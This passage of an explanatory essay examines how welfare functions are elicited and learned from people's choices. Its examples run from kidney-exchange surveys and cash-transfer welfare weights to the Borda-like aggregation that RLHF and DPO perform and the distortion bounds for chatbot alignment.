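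They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each of the first 100 participants listed four patient attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. Age was listed 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore. The figures were 53 and 5 for health-related behaviour such as diet and drug use, 44 and 9 for general health, and 18 and 5 for having dependents. The researchers kept age, health-related behaviour and general health.

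They then gave each attribute two values: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. That makes eight possible patients. For each of the 28 pairs of patients, a second group of 289 people chose who should get a single kidney. The researchers fitted the Bradley-Terry model, P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ), to the 8,092 answers, where pᵢ is patient i's score. This is the logit formula again, with each score equal to exp(b·u).

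| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drinks, cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, drinks a lot, healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, drinks a lot, cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, rarely drinks, cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, drinks a lot, healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, drinks a lot, cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

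The adapted algorithm uses these scores only to break ties. It first finds the largest number of patients it can match, then picks the way of matching that many patients that has the highest total score. In simulations of five years of daily matching, the standard and adapted algorithms both matched about 62% of patients. But the standard one matched every type at about that rate, while the adapted one matched the top type nearly twice as often as the bottom type. Almost all of the difference was among pairs whose blood types make them hard to match, because the others usually find a match anyway.

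The top patient's score is more than four times the next one's. The ratio reflects how reliably people choose the first patient over the second, which here is about 81% of the time. As Freedman and colleagues point out, it doesn't mean that saving the first patient is four times as important. If everyone thought a 30-year-old very slightly more deserving than a 31-year-old and always chose accordingly, the estimated ratio would grow without limit.

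To see whether the sizes of the scores mattered, the researchers replaced them with 1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on down to 0.993, in the same order. The simulated matches hardly changed, but they would change a great deal if the scores did more than break ties. Used as welfare weights, the original scores would put one patient of the top type ahead of four of the second type, whose scores total 0.94, while the replacement scores would put any two patients ahead of any one. Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties because the respondents never compared different numbers of patients. The survey therefore ranked eight kinds of patient but did not produce a full welfare function.

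Even the ranking depends on how the researchers asked the questions. The instructions gave age as an example of an attribute, which the researchers say probably encouraged people to name it. Respondents gave drinking more weight than cancer, but they were comparing five drinks a day with skin cancer in remission, and different examples might have reversed the order. They had no expert advice on how skin cancer in remission affects a patient's prospects, so they had to guess. On average, they spent seven minutes on the whole survey and at most 15 seconds on each choice.

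Asking people about whole policies rather than single patients could supply some of the missing trade-offs. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) describes an online platform that asks about policies for Covid-19 patients, using British data. The study compares asking questions at random with asking questions chosen by an algorithm designed to learn a person's preferences efficiently.

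### Asking the people affected

Freedman and colleagues say that a real kidney exchange would need to involve patients, donors, surgeons and hospital staff. In 2019, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues took a similar approach with a US nonprofit whose volunteers transport donated food. Their framework, WeBuildAI, lets the people involved in an allocation help design the algorithm. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) reports that the data cover 18 donors, volunteers, dispatchers and recipient organisations. Lee's team used pairwise comparisons to fit a separate utility function for each one, which scores possible recipients of a donation on eight features, including travel time, local poverty and weeks since the recipient's last donation.

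A utility in this sense measures how good a participant thinks it would be to send the food to a particular recipient. For a volunteer driver, that is mostly an opinion about policy rather than about the driver's own well-being. With hundreds of possible recipients and 18 scores for each, somebody still has to choose a rule for combining the scores.

Finocchiaro, Abebe and Shirali address this last choice in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*. They note that in standard allocation problems the designer sets the objective, such as utilitarian welfare, while participants state preferences only over the items. Participatory objective design would give participants a say in the objective too. But people can often see which objective suits them. If the school asked Dina and Eli to choose a welfare function for their timetables, Dina could pick the sum, which selects A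 and gives her 9 points, and Eli could pick maximin, which selects B and gives him 4.5. The school wouldn't learn from either answer what they think is fair. Asking outsiders avoids this problem, but then the people who decide won't live with the results.

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind used players' votes instead of a welfare function. People played an investment game for real money, starting with unequal wealth. An AI system trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) designed a rule for sharing out the group's revenue to win a majority of players' votes. The rule reduced the initial inequality and penalised players who took from the pool without contributing. It won more votes than several standard rules and rules designed by human players.

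Votes are easy to collect and need no common unit of utility. But they don't measure how much each voter gains or loses, so they can favour an outcome that every welfare function discussed so far ranks lower. Suppose one rule pays three players £6, £6 and £0, and another pays each player £5. If the players vote for whichever rule pays them more, the first wins by two votes to one, although the second has the higher sum, product and minimum (counting pounds as utility). The DeepMind result is encouraging because the winning rule helped poorer players, but the vote didn't guarantee that.

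### Combining people who disagree

The kidney survey pooled all 289 respondents as if they were one person whose choices varied. If 60% of people always favour the younger patient and 40% always favour the older one, the Bradley-Terry model gives the same result as if everyone had a 60% chance of choosing the younger. A planner might want to treat these cases differently, since the first includes a large minority with a firm objection. A follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), uses a model that lets preferences vary from person to person, which economists developed for the car market.

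A planner who knows each person's view must still combine them. Suppose one person favours the average, another Nash welfare and a third maximin. If each votes for one timetable, they choose A, C and B respectively, and the vote is tied. If they vote on one pair at a time, C beats both A and B by two to one. The result depends on the voting method, and Arrow's theorem applies to these rankings as it does to any others.

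People may disagree less about fairness than about what they want for themselves. Lee, Nigam and colleagues (2021), in *Participatory Algorithmic Management*, studied work scheduling with 25 shift workers and 3 managers. The workers' preferences about their own schedules varied from person to person, but their models of how a manager should treat staff fairly were more alike. The sample was small and covered only one kind of work. The study also found that taking part helped workers discover their preferences, so a planner can't assume that people's preferences are fully formed before they are asked.

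Some critics doubt that better surveys would be enough. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, use school assignment to argue that satisfying individual preferences over limited resources may hold back distributive justice. A family that ranks five schools has no way to object that there are too few good ones. Feffer, Skirpan and colleagues (2023), in *From Preference Elicitation to Participatory ML*, likewise question whether structured surveys amount to real participation in design, and propose ten dimensions for judging how far people have taken part. These objections concern who sets the agenda, since even a perfectly estimated welfare function could be used to rank a poor list of options.

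### Learning the function from a planner's decisions

Researchers might be able to infer a planner's welfare function from past decisions, without a survey. Pardeshi and colleagues give the example of US health officials, who made thousands of decisions about schools, restaurants and masks during the Covid pandemic. Their method assumes the planner maximises a power mean, possibly with a different weight on each person. The task is to find the power p, which sets the planner's aversion to inequality, and the weights if they are unknown.

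They consider two types of data. In the first, the planner gives each option a numerical welfare score. A power mean rises with p whenever utilities are unequal, so with equal weights a single exact score determines p. For timetable A, with utilities of 9 and 1, a score of 4 implies p = 0.5 and a score of 3 implies p = 0.

In the other type of data, the planner only picks the better of two options, and each choice narrows the range of p. A planner who picks C, which has utilities of 6 and 3.5, over A must have p below about 0.86. A planner who picks C over B, which has two utilities of 4.5, must have p above about −0.5.

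The number of choices needed grows slowly with the population because power means are not very flexible. With d people and known weights, the preferred option in any pair switches fewer than 2d times as p varies. So n comparisons divide the values of p into at most 2dn ranges, and all values in a range give the same answers. For 100 people and 20 comparisons, power means can produce at most 4,000 of the roughly one million possible patterns of answers. A value of p that fits many past decisions is therefore unlikely to fit them by luck, and should predict new ones fairly well.

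Pardeshi and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed grows as log d if the weights are known and as d log d if they are not. With numerical scores instead of comparisons, and known weights, the number needed doesn't depend on d. If a known share ρ of the comparisons are wrong at random, the number needed is multiplied by about 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is 4 when a quarter of them are wrong.

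A polynomial number of comparisons can still be large. For 100 people with known weights, the formula requires about 6 million comparisons to guarantee, with 95% probability, an error rate within 10 percentage points of the best possible. Such guarantees cover the worst case and are usually pessimistic, but few officials leave a record of anywhere near that many decisions.

The experiments in *Learning Social Welfare Functions* test the algorithm and don't measure anyone's values. The 18 utility functions come from the food nonprofit, but Pardeshi and colleagues chose p and the weights themselves, used them to generate noisy scores and comparisons, and checked whether the algorithm could recover them. Its estimates were more accurate with more data and less noise. Estimates of p from comparisons were less stable when the true value was −1.62 than when it was 1.62, perhaps because changing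 a negative p affects the model's fit less. If so, the method estimates p least precisely for planners who care most about the worst-off.

A more basic limitation is that the method takes everyone's utilities as known. In the original units, the planner who picks C over both A and B must have p between −0.5 and 0.86, which rules out maximin, because maximin would have picked B. If we multiply Eli's utilities by 4, as before, the same decisions imply only that p is below about 0.12, so maximin can explain them. An analyst who is wrong about the exchange rate between Dina's points and Eli's will therefore misread the planner's attitude to inequality. Pardeshi and colleagues leave the case of estimated utilities to future work.

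### Welfare weights implied by a cash-transfer programme

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, study PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme that paid cash to poor families. Such a programme may put one household ahead of another because the first would benefit more or because policymakers gave its benefit more weight. To separate the two, the researchers use machine learning to estimate the programme's effect on each household. They then look for the welfare weights on households and on different outcomes that would best explain who had priority.

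PROGRESA gave priority to indigenous households, among others. Yet Björkegren and colleagues find that the programme implicitly gave these households a lower welfare weight, because they also benefited more. If the programme ranks households by welfare weight multiplied by gain, a large enough gain can give a household priority despite a lower weight.

| Household | Priority score | Estimated gain | Implied welfare weight |
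|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 1.2 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Other | 1.0 | 2 | 0.5 |

The indigenous household is ahead in the queue, but by less than its larger gain would justify if both households had equal weights. If better data showed that both households gain 2, the implied weights would be 0.6 for the indigenous household and 0.5 for the other, and the conclusion would reverse. Errors in the estimated effects therefore cause errors in the inferred values. The total gain also depends on how the analyst trades off one outcome against another, such as a child's schooling against the family's spending, so the method must infer those weights as well.

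In a summary for VoxDev, a website about development research, the researchers suggest using the method to audit existing policies. They cite recent evidence that the people who benefit most from a cash transfer are not always the poorest. A government that gives priority to the poorest could use an audit to learn how much total benefit it is giving up, and decide whether it accepts that loss.

The method gives weaker evidence of what policymakers wanted. Suppose the officials in the example believed that both households would gain the same amount. Their priorities would then reflect a weight on the indigenous household 1.2 times the weight on the other, and the lower weight in the table would come from a mistaken forecast. An analyst can't distinguish unusual values from a mistake using the allocation alone, and would need some record of what officials believed at the time. Pardeshi and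 colleagues face the same problem, and deal with it by assuming that health officials were acting in the public interest and roughly maximising some welfare function.

There may also be no single set of values to find. Manski (2025) notes in *What is the general Welfare?* that democracies make policy through a political process that need not maximise any welfare function. An analyst could calculate the welfare weights that would justify a subsidy even if it exists because two parties traded votes.

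### Citizens' own views about distribution

Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, also criticizes how economists choose welfare functions. They usually assume that each person's utility depends only on their own circumstances, and then decide themselves how much weight the welfare function should give to inequality. But many people have views about how income, health care or opportunity should be distributed. Manski would include these views in each person's utility, so that even a plain utilitarian sum would reflect them.

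For example, suppose a school can offer extra help to a share φ of its pupils, who all look alike on file, and that the help is worth 1 point to each pupil who gets it. Suppose also that everyone dislikes unequal access, at a cost of 3φ(1 − φ) points each. Following one of Manski's models, average utility then changes by

φ − 3φ(1 − φ)

If the school has places for half its pupils, filling them changes the average by 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so the best policy is to help nobody. With places for 80%, the change is 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, so the school should fill them all. The best policy switches from filling no places to filling all of them when there are places for two-thirds of the pupils. A planner who counted only the pupils' own gains would fill every place in both cases.

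The school could not learn about this dislike of inequality by watching who accepts help. Each pupil offered a place would take it, because one pupil's decision has practically no effect on how equal the school is. Manski proves this as a general result. If a better outcome for yourself always raises your utility, whatever the distribution, and your own choice doesn't affect the distribution, you will choose as if you were entirely self-interested, however much you care about equality. If you were in charge of the policy, you might give up some of your own gain to make access more equal. Manski admits that the result fits badly with some behaviour, such as small donations to large charities. But it means that most records of ordinary choices, however extensive, provide little evidence of which welfare function people want.

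Economists usually leave such preferences out so that the allocation does not depend on how much benevolence and malevolence there happens to be in the population, as Marc Fleurbaey explains in a passage Manski quotes. If a person's wish for equality counts, it is hard to see why a neighbour's wish to keep a minority out of good schools should not, and Manski accepts that some people want more inequality or favour discrimination. His approach respects people's actual preferences more fully, but a planner who adopts it has to count objectionable preferences too or find a principle for excluding them. A planner who puts utilities that already include a dislike of inequality into a function such as Nash welfare, which also favours equality, risks counting the same concern twice.

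Manski expects little progress from records of choices and recommends surveys that ask people what they would do in hypothetical situations, including under policies that no government has tried. Because descriptions of these situations always leave something out, he has proposed asking for the probability of each choice instead of a definite answer. Health economists run surveys on how people weigh equality against total health, but Manski says that the information needed to find the best policy is not yet available. Until it is, he suggests working out the best policy under several assumptions about what people prefer. For the school with places for half its pupils, filling the places is right if the 3 in the formula is replaced by any number below 2, so a survey would only need to show whether the number is above or below 2.

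## Theorems on what consistent choices leave undetermined

Pardeshi and colleagues took everyone's utilities as known, but a designer usually has to estimate them from choices. Suppose that people choose in line with their own utilities, apart from some random noise, and that the analyst can collect as many choices as she likes. The next section covers people who choose against their own interest. Throughout this section, "utility" has its choice sense. Even under these ideal conditions, choices don't provide all the information a welfare function requires, and theorists have worked out fairly exactly what is missing.

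### What one person's choices reveal

A ranking doesn't show how strongly someone prefers one option to another. A reader who prefers long summaries to medium ones and medium ones to short ones might have utilities of 4, 1 and 0, or of 4, 3.9 and 0. Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2015) still use rankings in *Optimal social choice functions*, because most people find it much easier to compare options than to assign numbers to them.

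Noisy choices are more informative than consistent ones. Under the logit model with b = 1, a reader who picks long over medium 95% of the time has a utility difference of about 3 between them. The analyst can infer this difference only because the reader's choices are inconsistent. If b is so large that the reader always picks the better option, the analyst again learns only the order.

Even repeated choices never reveal the zero point of utility, because only utility differences enter the logit formula. Choices also reveal nothing about an option that nobody was offered. If no reader has ever seen a summary in bullet points, its utility appears in none of the probabilities, and any value fits the data. The utilities of two options can be compared only if a chain of comparisons connects them. If a reader compares short with medium summaries, and bullet points with tables, but never an option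 from one pair with an option from the other, the utility gap between the pairs remains unknown.

Engineers fill such gaps by assuming that utility depends on features of a response, so that what they learn about one response applies to others. This can go wrong even when the data are complete. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem by Ge and colleagues about models that score responses by a weighted sum of features. For most standard ways of fitting the weights, there are cases in which every rater prefers one response to another but the fitted model ranks them in the opposite order. This can happen because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons at once, so the comparisons with the most influence on the fit can override a unanimous one.

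### Zero points and the choice of welfare function

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about how long a chatbot's summaries should be when there are three equally common types of reader.

| Type of reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

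Short and long summaries tie for the highest average utility, and medium ones come last. The next table shows the scores after a constant is added to all the utilities of some types, which changes nobody's choices. Each cell gives the scores for short, medium and long, in that order.

| Added to A, B and C | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 4, 3, 4 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 4, 0, 4 | 12, 11, 12 | 64, 25, 0 | 4, 1, 0 |
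| 0, 4, 4 | 12, 11, 12 | 0, 25, 64 | 0, 1, 4 |

Short and long have the same utilitarian sum in every row, one point higher than medium's. Under both Nash welfare and maximin, the best option is medium in the top row, short in the middle row and long in the bottom row. An analyst with unlimited records of what each type chooses couldn't tell which row is true, so she could compute the utilitarian choice but not the Nash or maximin choice.

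Proposition 3.1 of Shirali and colleagues generalises this. For the proof, let r₁ and r₂ be the lists of everyone's utilities from two responses, and let f be the rule that turns a list into a score.

1. Adding any list of constants c to both r₁ and r₂ leaves all choices unchanged, so it must not change which response f ranks higher.
2. The comparison can therefore depend only on the differences, r₂ − r₁. Shirali and colleagues write f(r₂ + c) − f(r₁ + c) = ψ(r₂ − r₁) for some function ψ.
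3. Setting c = −r₁ shows that f(r) = f(0) + ψ(r) for every list r.
4. Putting this back into the equation gives ψ(r + Δ) = ψ(r) + ψ(Δ). If f is continuous, the only functions with this property are weighted sums.

Step 2 is slightly too strong, because the exponential of a weighted sum would also give a stable ranking. But that ranking is the same as the weighted sum's, so the practical conclusion holds. The conclusion is also close to a result that D'Aspremont and Gevers derived from the axioms. They showed that a planner who can compare gains in utility but not levels must rank outcomes by a sum of utilities, and logit choices reveal gains but not levels.

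But they supply comparable gains only if everyone chooses with the same amount of noise. Suppose type B readers are more careful than the others, with b = 3 instead of 1. The same choices then imply that their utilities are a third as large, at 1.33, 0.33 and 0. The sums become 1.33 for short, 2.33 for medium and 4 for long, which makes long the outright winner. Comparing utilities between people therefore depends on assuming a common b, which choices can't confirm because they reveal only the product of b and the utility difference.

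Shirali and colleagues conclude that the average is the natural objective, because any other weighted sum would count people unequally. This supports using the average with this kind of data, but it is a weak argument against maximin, whose supporters can look for zero points elsewhere, for instance in what people need to live on. Shirali and colleagues also call the choice of rule a social and policy question.

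### How pooled comparisons favour the middle

So far the analyst has known which type each choice came from, but chatbot developers usually pool their raters' comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a single Bradley-Terry score to the pooled comparisons, then train the chatbot to give high-scoring answers without moving too far from its original behaviour. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate score and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, with the same result in theory.

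With b = 1, the three types of reader choose between summaries as follows.

| Comparison | A | B | C | All readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short over medium | 27% | 95% | 27% | 49.7% |
| Long over medium | 95% | 27% | 27% | 49.7% |
| Short over long | 2% | 98% | 50% | 50.0% |

Medium beats each of the others by 50.3% to 49.7%, although it has the lowest average utility. Type B prefers short to medium by 3 points, which puts its chance of choosing short 45 percentage points above 50%. Types A and C each prefer medium to short by 1 point, which puts their chance of choosing short 23 percentage points below 50%. Because the logistic curve flattens, a preference three times as strong moves the choice probability less than twice as far, and the two mild preferences narrowly outweigh the strong one.

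A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these readers scores the medium length about 0.01 above the other lengths, although its average utility is 0.33 below theirs. More comparisons would make the analyst more confident in the 0.01 estimate without correcting it.

The fitted model applies the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point from each voter for every other option the voter ranks below it. This amounts to scoring each option by how often it would beat a randomly drawn rival. Here medium wins 50.3% of its comparisons with the other two lengths, and short and long win 49.8% each.

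Halpern and colleagues prove that ranking responses by score and by win rate always gives the same order if every response has its own free score and the data are unlimited. At the best fit, the model's predicted win rate for each response, averaged over its rivals, must equal the actual one, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. The predicted win rate rises with the score, so the response with the higher actual win rate has the higher score. In the kidney survey, too, the eight patient types had the same order by score as by share of comparisons won.

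Versions of this result go back to Zermelo, and to Bradley and Terry. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell applied it to RLHF in 2023, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to DPO. When people really disagree, fitting the model amounts to holding a vote under a rule the developers chose unintentionally, not to estimating one shared utility function from noisy choices.

Some planners might welcome a rule that finds the compromise, and Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours broad acceptability over intense support from one group. But the Borda count doesn't reliably protect minorities. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of people have a utility of 1 for one answer and 0.5 for another. The other 10% find the first answer offensive and have utilities of −10 and 0.5. The offensive answer has a lower average utility than the other (−0.1 compared with 0.5),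 yet it wins 56% of comparisons.

The outcome also depends on how noisy readers' choices are and on the mix of responses that raters see, neither of which has any bearing on welfare. With b = 0.5 instead of 1, short beats medium in 52% of comparisons, so noisier readers would get a different summary from the same utilities. Shirali and colleagues describe two equally common types with these utilities.

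| Type | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 4 |

Response 2 has the highest average. If response 3 makes up 2% of the responses in the comparisons, and the other two are equally common, the Borda count ranks response 2 above response 1. At 4%, the order reverses. This is a practical problem for chatbots because they produce many near-copies of the same answer, and a response that does well against that answer gains from every copy. Procaccia and colleagues, whose work Halpern and colleagues survey, propose giving less weight to responses that have many others close to them, which requires the designer to decide when two responses count as close.

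To estimate how common such reversals might be, Shirali and colleagues estimated utilities for groups of respondents in 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking in 306 of 1,519 questions, and the top option in 136. In half of these cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough. These figures suggest that the ranking is stable for most questions, but they are a rough guide because the estimates assume that everyone in a group shares one utility function.

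### What a second answer from the same person adds

No method can recover the average from pooled comparisons when each anonymous person contributes only one. In the summaries example, suppose 32.4% of readers prefer long to short by 4 points, and the other 67.6% prefer short to long by 1 point. Long then wins 50% of comparisons, and the average favours long by 0.62. If "long" and "short" are swapped, the win rate is still 50%, but the average favours short. The two populations produce identical data, so no method can distinguish them.

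Shirali and colleagues prove a more general version by dilution. They take any population, multiply everyone's utilities by 100, and add 99 indifferent people for each original member. The average utility of every response stays the same, but at least 99% of the answers are now coin tosses. As the multiple grows, the data approach pure noise whatever the true ranking is, so no method can reliably find the ranking from a fixed number of comparisons. This proof needs utilities with no upper limit, whereas the argument from swapped populations works with modest ones.

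Asking each person the same question twice can help distinguish indifference from disagreement. Long wins half the time both in a population of indifferent readers and in one split evenly between people who prefer long by 4 points and people who prefer short by 4 points. But the indifferent readers give the same answer both times in 50% of cases, while the divided readers do so in 96%.

That assumes fresh noise each time. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, everyone in both populations gives the same answer twice, and the second answer adds no information. Shirali and colleagues instead train a model on pairs of different questions answered by the same person, and use it to predict what would happen if the two questions were the same. From these predictions they estimate how much preferences vary, and they use the estimate to correct DPO. In a small simulated environment,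 the corrected version moved from the middling responses that DPO favoured towards those with the highest average.

Under further assumptions, a little more data per person can identify the whole mix of types. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough in some models where utility is a weighted sum of known features, and that asking people to pick the best of three options works in a related model. How long people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel. Halpern and colleagues add that a designer who knows the mix of types can maximise any welfare function. But when utility is a weighted sum of features, a response whose features are all zero has zero utility for everyone. The model therefore assumes the missing zero point, and a designer who uses maximin or Nash welfare relies on that assumption. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social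 Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses the same assumption about features to put utilitarian objectives and objectives that limit harm into one framework.

An analyst who already knows the types can recover the average by asking one reader of each type about each comparison and keeping the answers only if all three agree. In the summaries example, all three choose short over medium 6.9% of the time (0.27 × 0.95 × 0.27) and medium over short 2.5% of the time. Short therefore wins 73% of the unanimous cases. This is the logit probability for a utility difference of 1, which matches the summed utilities of 4 for short and 3 for medium. The logistic curve no longer distorts the result because multiplying the odds of independent choices adds the utility differences.

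This approach leaves more than 90% of the comparisons unused. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any objective that trains the chatbot directly and is guaranteed to find the best policy must discard the disagreements in this way. The alternative is to fit a separate model for each type and average them, which uses all the data but takes more training and storage.

A test of the unanimity method used a language model, Llama-3-8B, with real chatbot conversations and simulated raters who liked long, short or medium-length text. A score fitted to the pooled answers agreed with the true average on 89.6% of test pairs, and one fitted to unanimous answers agreed on 93.9%. For chatbots trained directly on the comparisons, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. Pooling lowered agreement by 4.3 percentage points in both cases, a fairly small loss in this test.

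### How much welfare a method can lose

When no method can be sure of finding the best option, a designer may still want to know how bad the chosen one could be. Distortion measures this as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves from limited data. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best average utility.

Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced the idea for voting, and Boutilier and colleagues use an example to illustrate that any rule without randomness can do very badly. Suppose 100 people rank ten options, half of them putting x first and half y, and each person has one point of utility to spread over the options. The rule has to pick one option, say x. But the supporters of x might be indifferent, with 0.1 for every option, while the supporters of y have 1 for y and 0 for everything else. Option x then has a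 total utility of 5 and y has 55, so the ratio is 11.

Tossing a coin between x and y would give 30 on average and cut the ratio to 1.8. But Boutilier and colleagues prove that randomising can't remove the problem. With m options, there are sets of rankings for which every rule has a distortion of at least √m/3, and the distortion of the best rules grows at close to that rate. For 100 options, this lower bound is 3.3.

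Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, apply the idea to chatbots. They assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses by the logit formula with the same b. Since noise reveals something about intensity, the losses no longer have to grow with the number of options. But if each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

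(b/2) · (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b))

when there are many options. This is about 1.08 at b = 1, where someone choosing between utilities of 1 and 0 picks the better option 73% of the time. At b = 5, where they do so 99.3% of the time, it is about 2.5. The formula is the slope of the logistic curve at zero divided by its average slope between 0 and 1, so it measures how far the curve is from a straight line. With a straight line the win rates would reveal average utilities exactly.

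The proof constructs a population whose choices don't reveal the best option. At b = 5, for example, 2.5% of people have a utility of 1 for one special option and 0 for the rest, while the other 97.5% have 0 for the special option and 0.01 for each of the others. Every pair of options then splits 50:50. The special option has an average utility of about 0.025 and the others about 0.01, but a method that uses only these comparisons can do no better than pick at random among the many options.

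Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It trains the chatbot so that people would not prefer any other policy's answers to its own more than half the time. The guarantee doesn't depend on which responses the raters compared or how far the chatbot may move from its original behaviour. For b = 5, Gölz and colleagues report the following results.

| Method | Distortion if the chatbot may change freely | Distortion if it must stay close to its original behaviour |
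|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least 2.5 | At least 2.5 |
| Nash learning | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| RLHF and DPO | Above 2.5, at most 6.4 | Can grow exponentially with b, or without limit |

RLHF does worse in the last column because it can use its limited freedom on the wrong answer. An example loosely based on their proof has three answers.

| Group | Answer X | Answer Y | Answer Z |
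|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Suppose the original chatbot almost never gives answer Z, and the limit on change keeps it that way, so the choice is effectively between X and Y. With b = 5, people prefer X to Y 71% of the time. But if Z appears in the comparisons more than about 110 times as often as X or Y, the fitted scores for X and Y depend mostly on how often each beats Z. X beats Z 3.2% of the time, and Y beats Z 3.6% of the time because a few people like Y very much. RLHF therefore moves the chatbot to Y, which has less than a sixth of the average utility of X. Nash learning picks X because it uses the direct comparison between X and Y.

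Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard of language models, has ranked models by the same Bradley-Terry fit, so its top model could in principle be much less useful on average than a lower-ranked one. The leaderboard also compares new and highly ranked models more often than others, and the fit is sensitive to such uneven sampling.

Collecting more answers per person doesn't automatically lower the bound. It still applies to every method, including RLHF and Nash learning, that gives an option at most a 1/m chance of being chosen if it loses to every other option in pairwise contests. A method might beat the bound by looking for patterns in each person's answers, but it would sometimes have to give such an option more than a 1/m chance.

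### Worst cases and typical cases

A distortion of 2.5 is a guarantee for the least favourable population. The proof uses an unusual population in which hardly anybody gets much from any option, and choosing the wrong option lowers welfare by 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratio also depends on the zero point of utility, which choices don't reveal. If everyone's utilities were one point higher, their choices would be the same but the ratio would fall from 2.5 to about 1.01. The assumption that utilities lie between 0 and 1 rules out this shift, so the bound depends partly on a convention about scales.

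The Borda count shows how far worst and average cases can differ. With noiseless rankings its distortion is infinite, since it can choose an option that many people rank second and nobody values at all. Yet Boutilier and colleagues prove that if each person's utility for each option is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the Borda count has the highest expected welfare of any rule that uses rankings. With three options, the expected utilities of a person's first, second and third choices are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, which are equally spaced, like the points the Borda count gives to each rank. Real preferences are neither independent nor uniform, so this result doesn't describe a typical population either.

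When choices are noiseless, the theoretical bound on distortion is infinite, so measurements on real ratings are more useful. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) treated 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities and simulated one comparison for each person in the training data. They measured distortion in six overlapping groups, including people with children and people who work from home. In the noiseless case, Nash learning's average distortion in its worst group was 1.28.

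Brodkey and colleagues' own method can give different groups different answers. It has the same worst-case bound as Nash learning, but the bound holds for every group at once. The distortion in its worst group was 1.08. They also prove that a group's distortion approaches 1 if nearly all its members share a favourite answer, provided the limit on change allows the chatbot to give it. So the losses come from disagreement within a group, and the bound is much less of a concern for a designer who can divide people into groups with similar tastes.

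These numbers probably overstate how well the methods work, because the experiment kept every method close to an even mix of the four coffees, which limits how badly any of them can do. The even mix itself, with no learning, had a worst-group distortion of 1.12, better than Nash learning. Learning from the whole population raised average welfare but lowered it for several groups. The study also treats different people's ratings as comparable, and four coffees are far less varied than the things people ask a chatbot.

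### Inferring rewards from behaviour over time

Many decisions have consequences that unfold later, and this leaves more about a person's utility undetermined. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer someone's reward function, meaning the utility they gain at each step, from a record of their behaviour. The record doesn't identify the reward function, because many different reward functions would produce the same behaviour.

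If a person always takes the best action, even a reward of zero for everything fits the person's choices, because every action is then equally good. Noisy choices rule out that reward but still fit many others. Cleo, who goes to revision instead of a paid shift on 73 afternoons in a hundred, must value revision and everything that follows from it 1 point more than the shift. Her attendance would be the same whether she enjoyed the session 1 point more than the shift and didn't care about the exam, or enjoyed it 1 point less and expected it to improve her result by an amount worth 2 points.

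The general pattern is simple. Attach any number Φ(s) to each situation s a person can be in. Then change the reward for moving from s to a new situation s′ like this:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the factor by which the person discounts the next step. Whatever the change adds at one step, it takes away at the next, after discounting. Over a long enough sequence, the total for every plan shifts by the same amount, −Φ of the starting situation, so the person has no reason to behave differently. For Cleo, with no discounting, let Φ be 2 for having revised and 0 for everything else. Her reward for the session rises from −1 to 1 and her reward from the exam falls from 2 to 0, which turns the second explanation into the first. In a one-off choice, each person's utilities have one free constant. Here there is a free number for every situation.

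This matters once a policy changes the consequences of Cleo's choices, though not for predicting her behaviour while everything stays the same. If the school cancels the exam, a Cleo who enjoys revision will still attend on 73 afternoons in a hundred, while one who was revising for the result will attend on 27.

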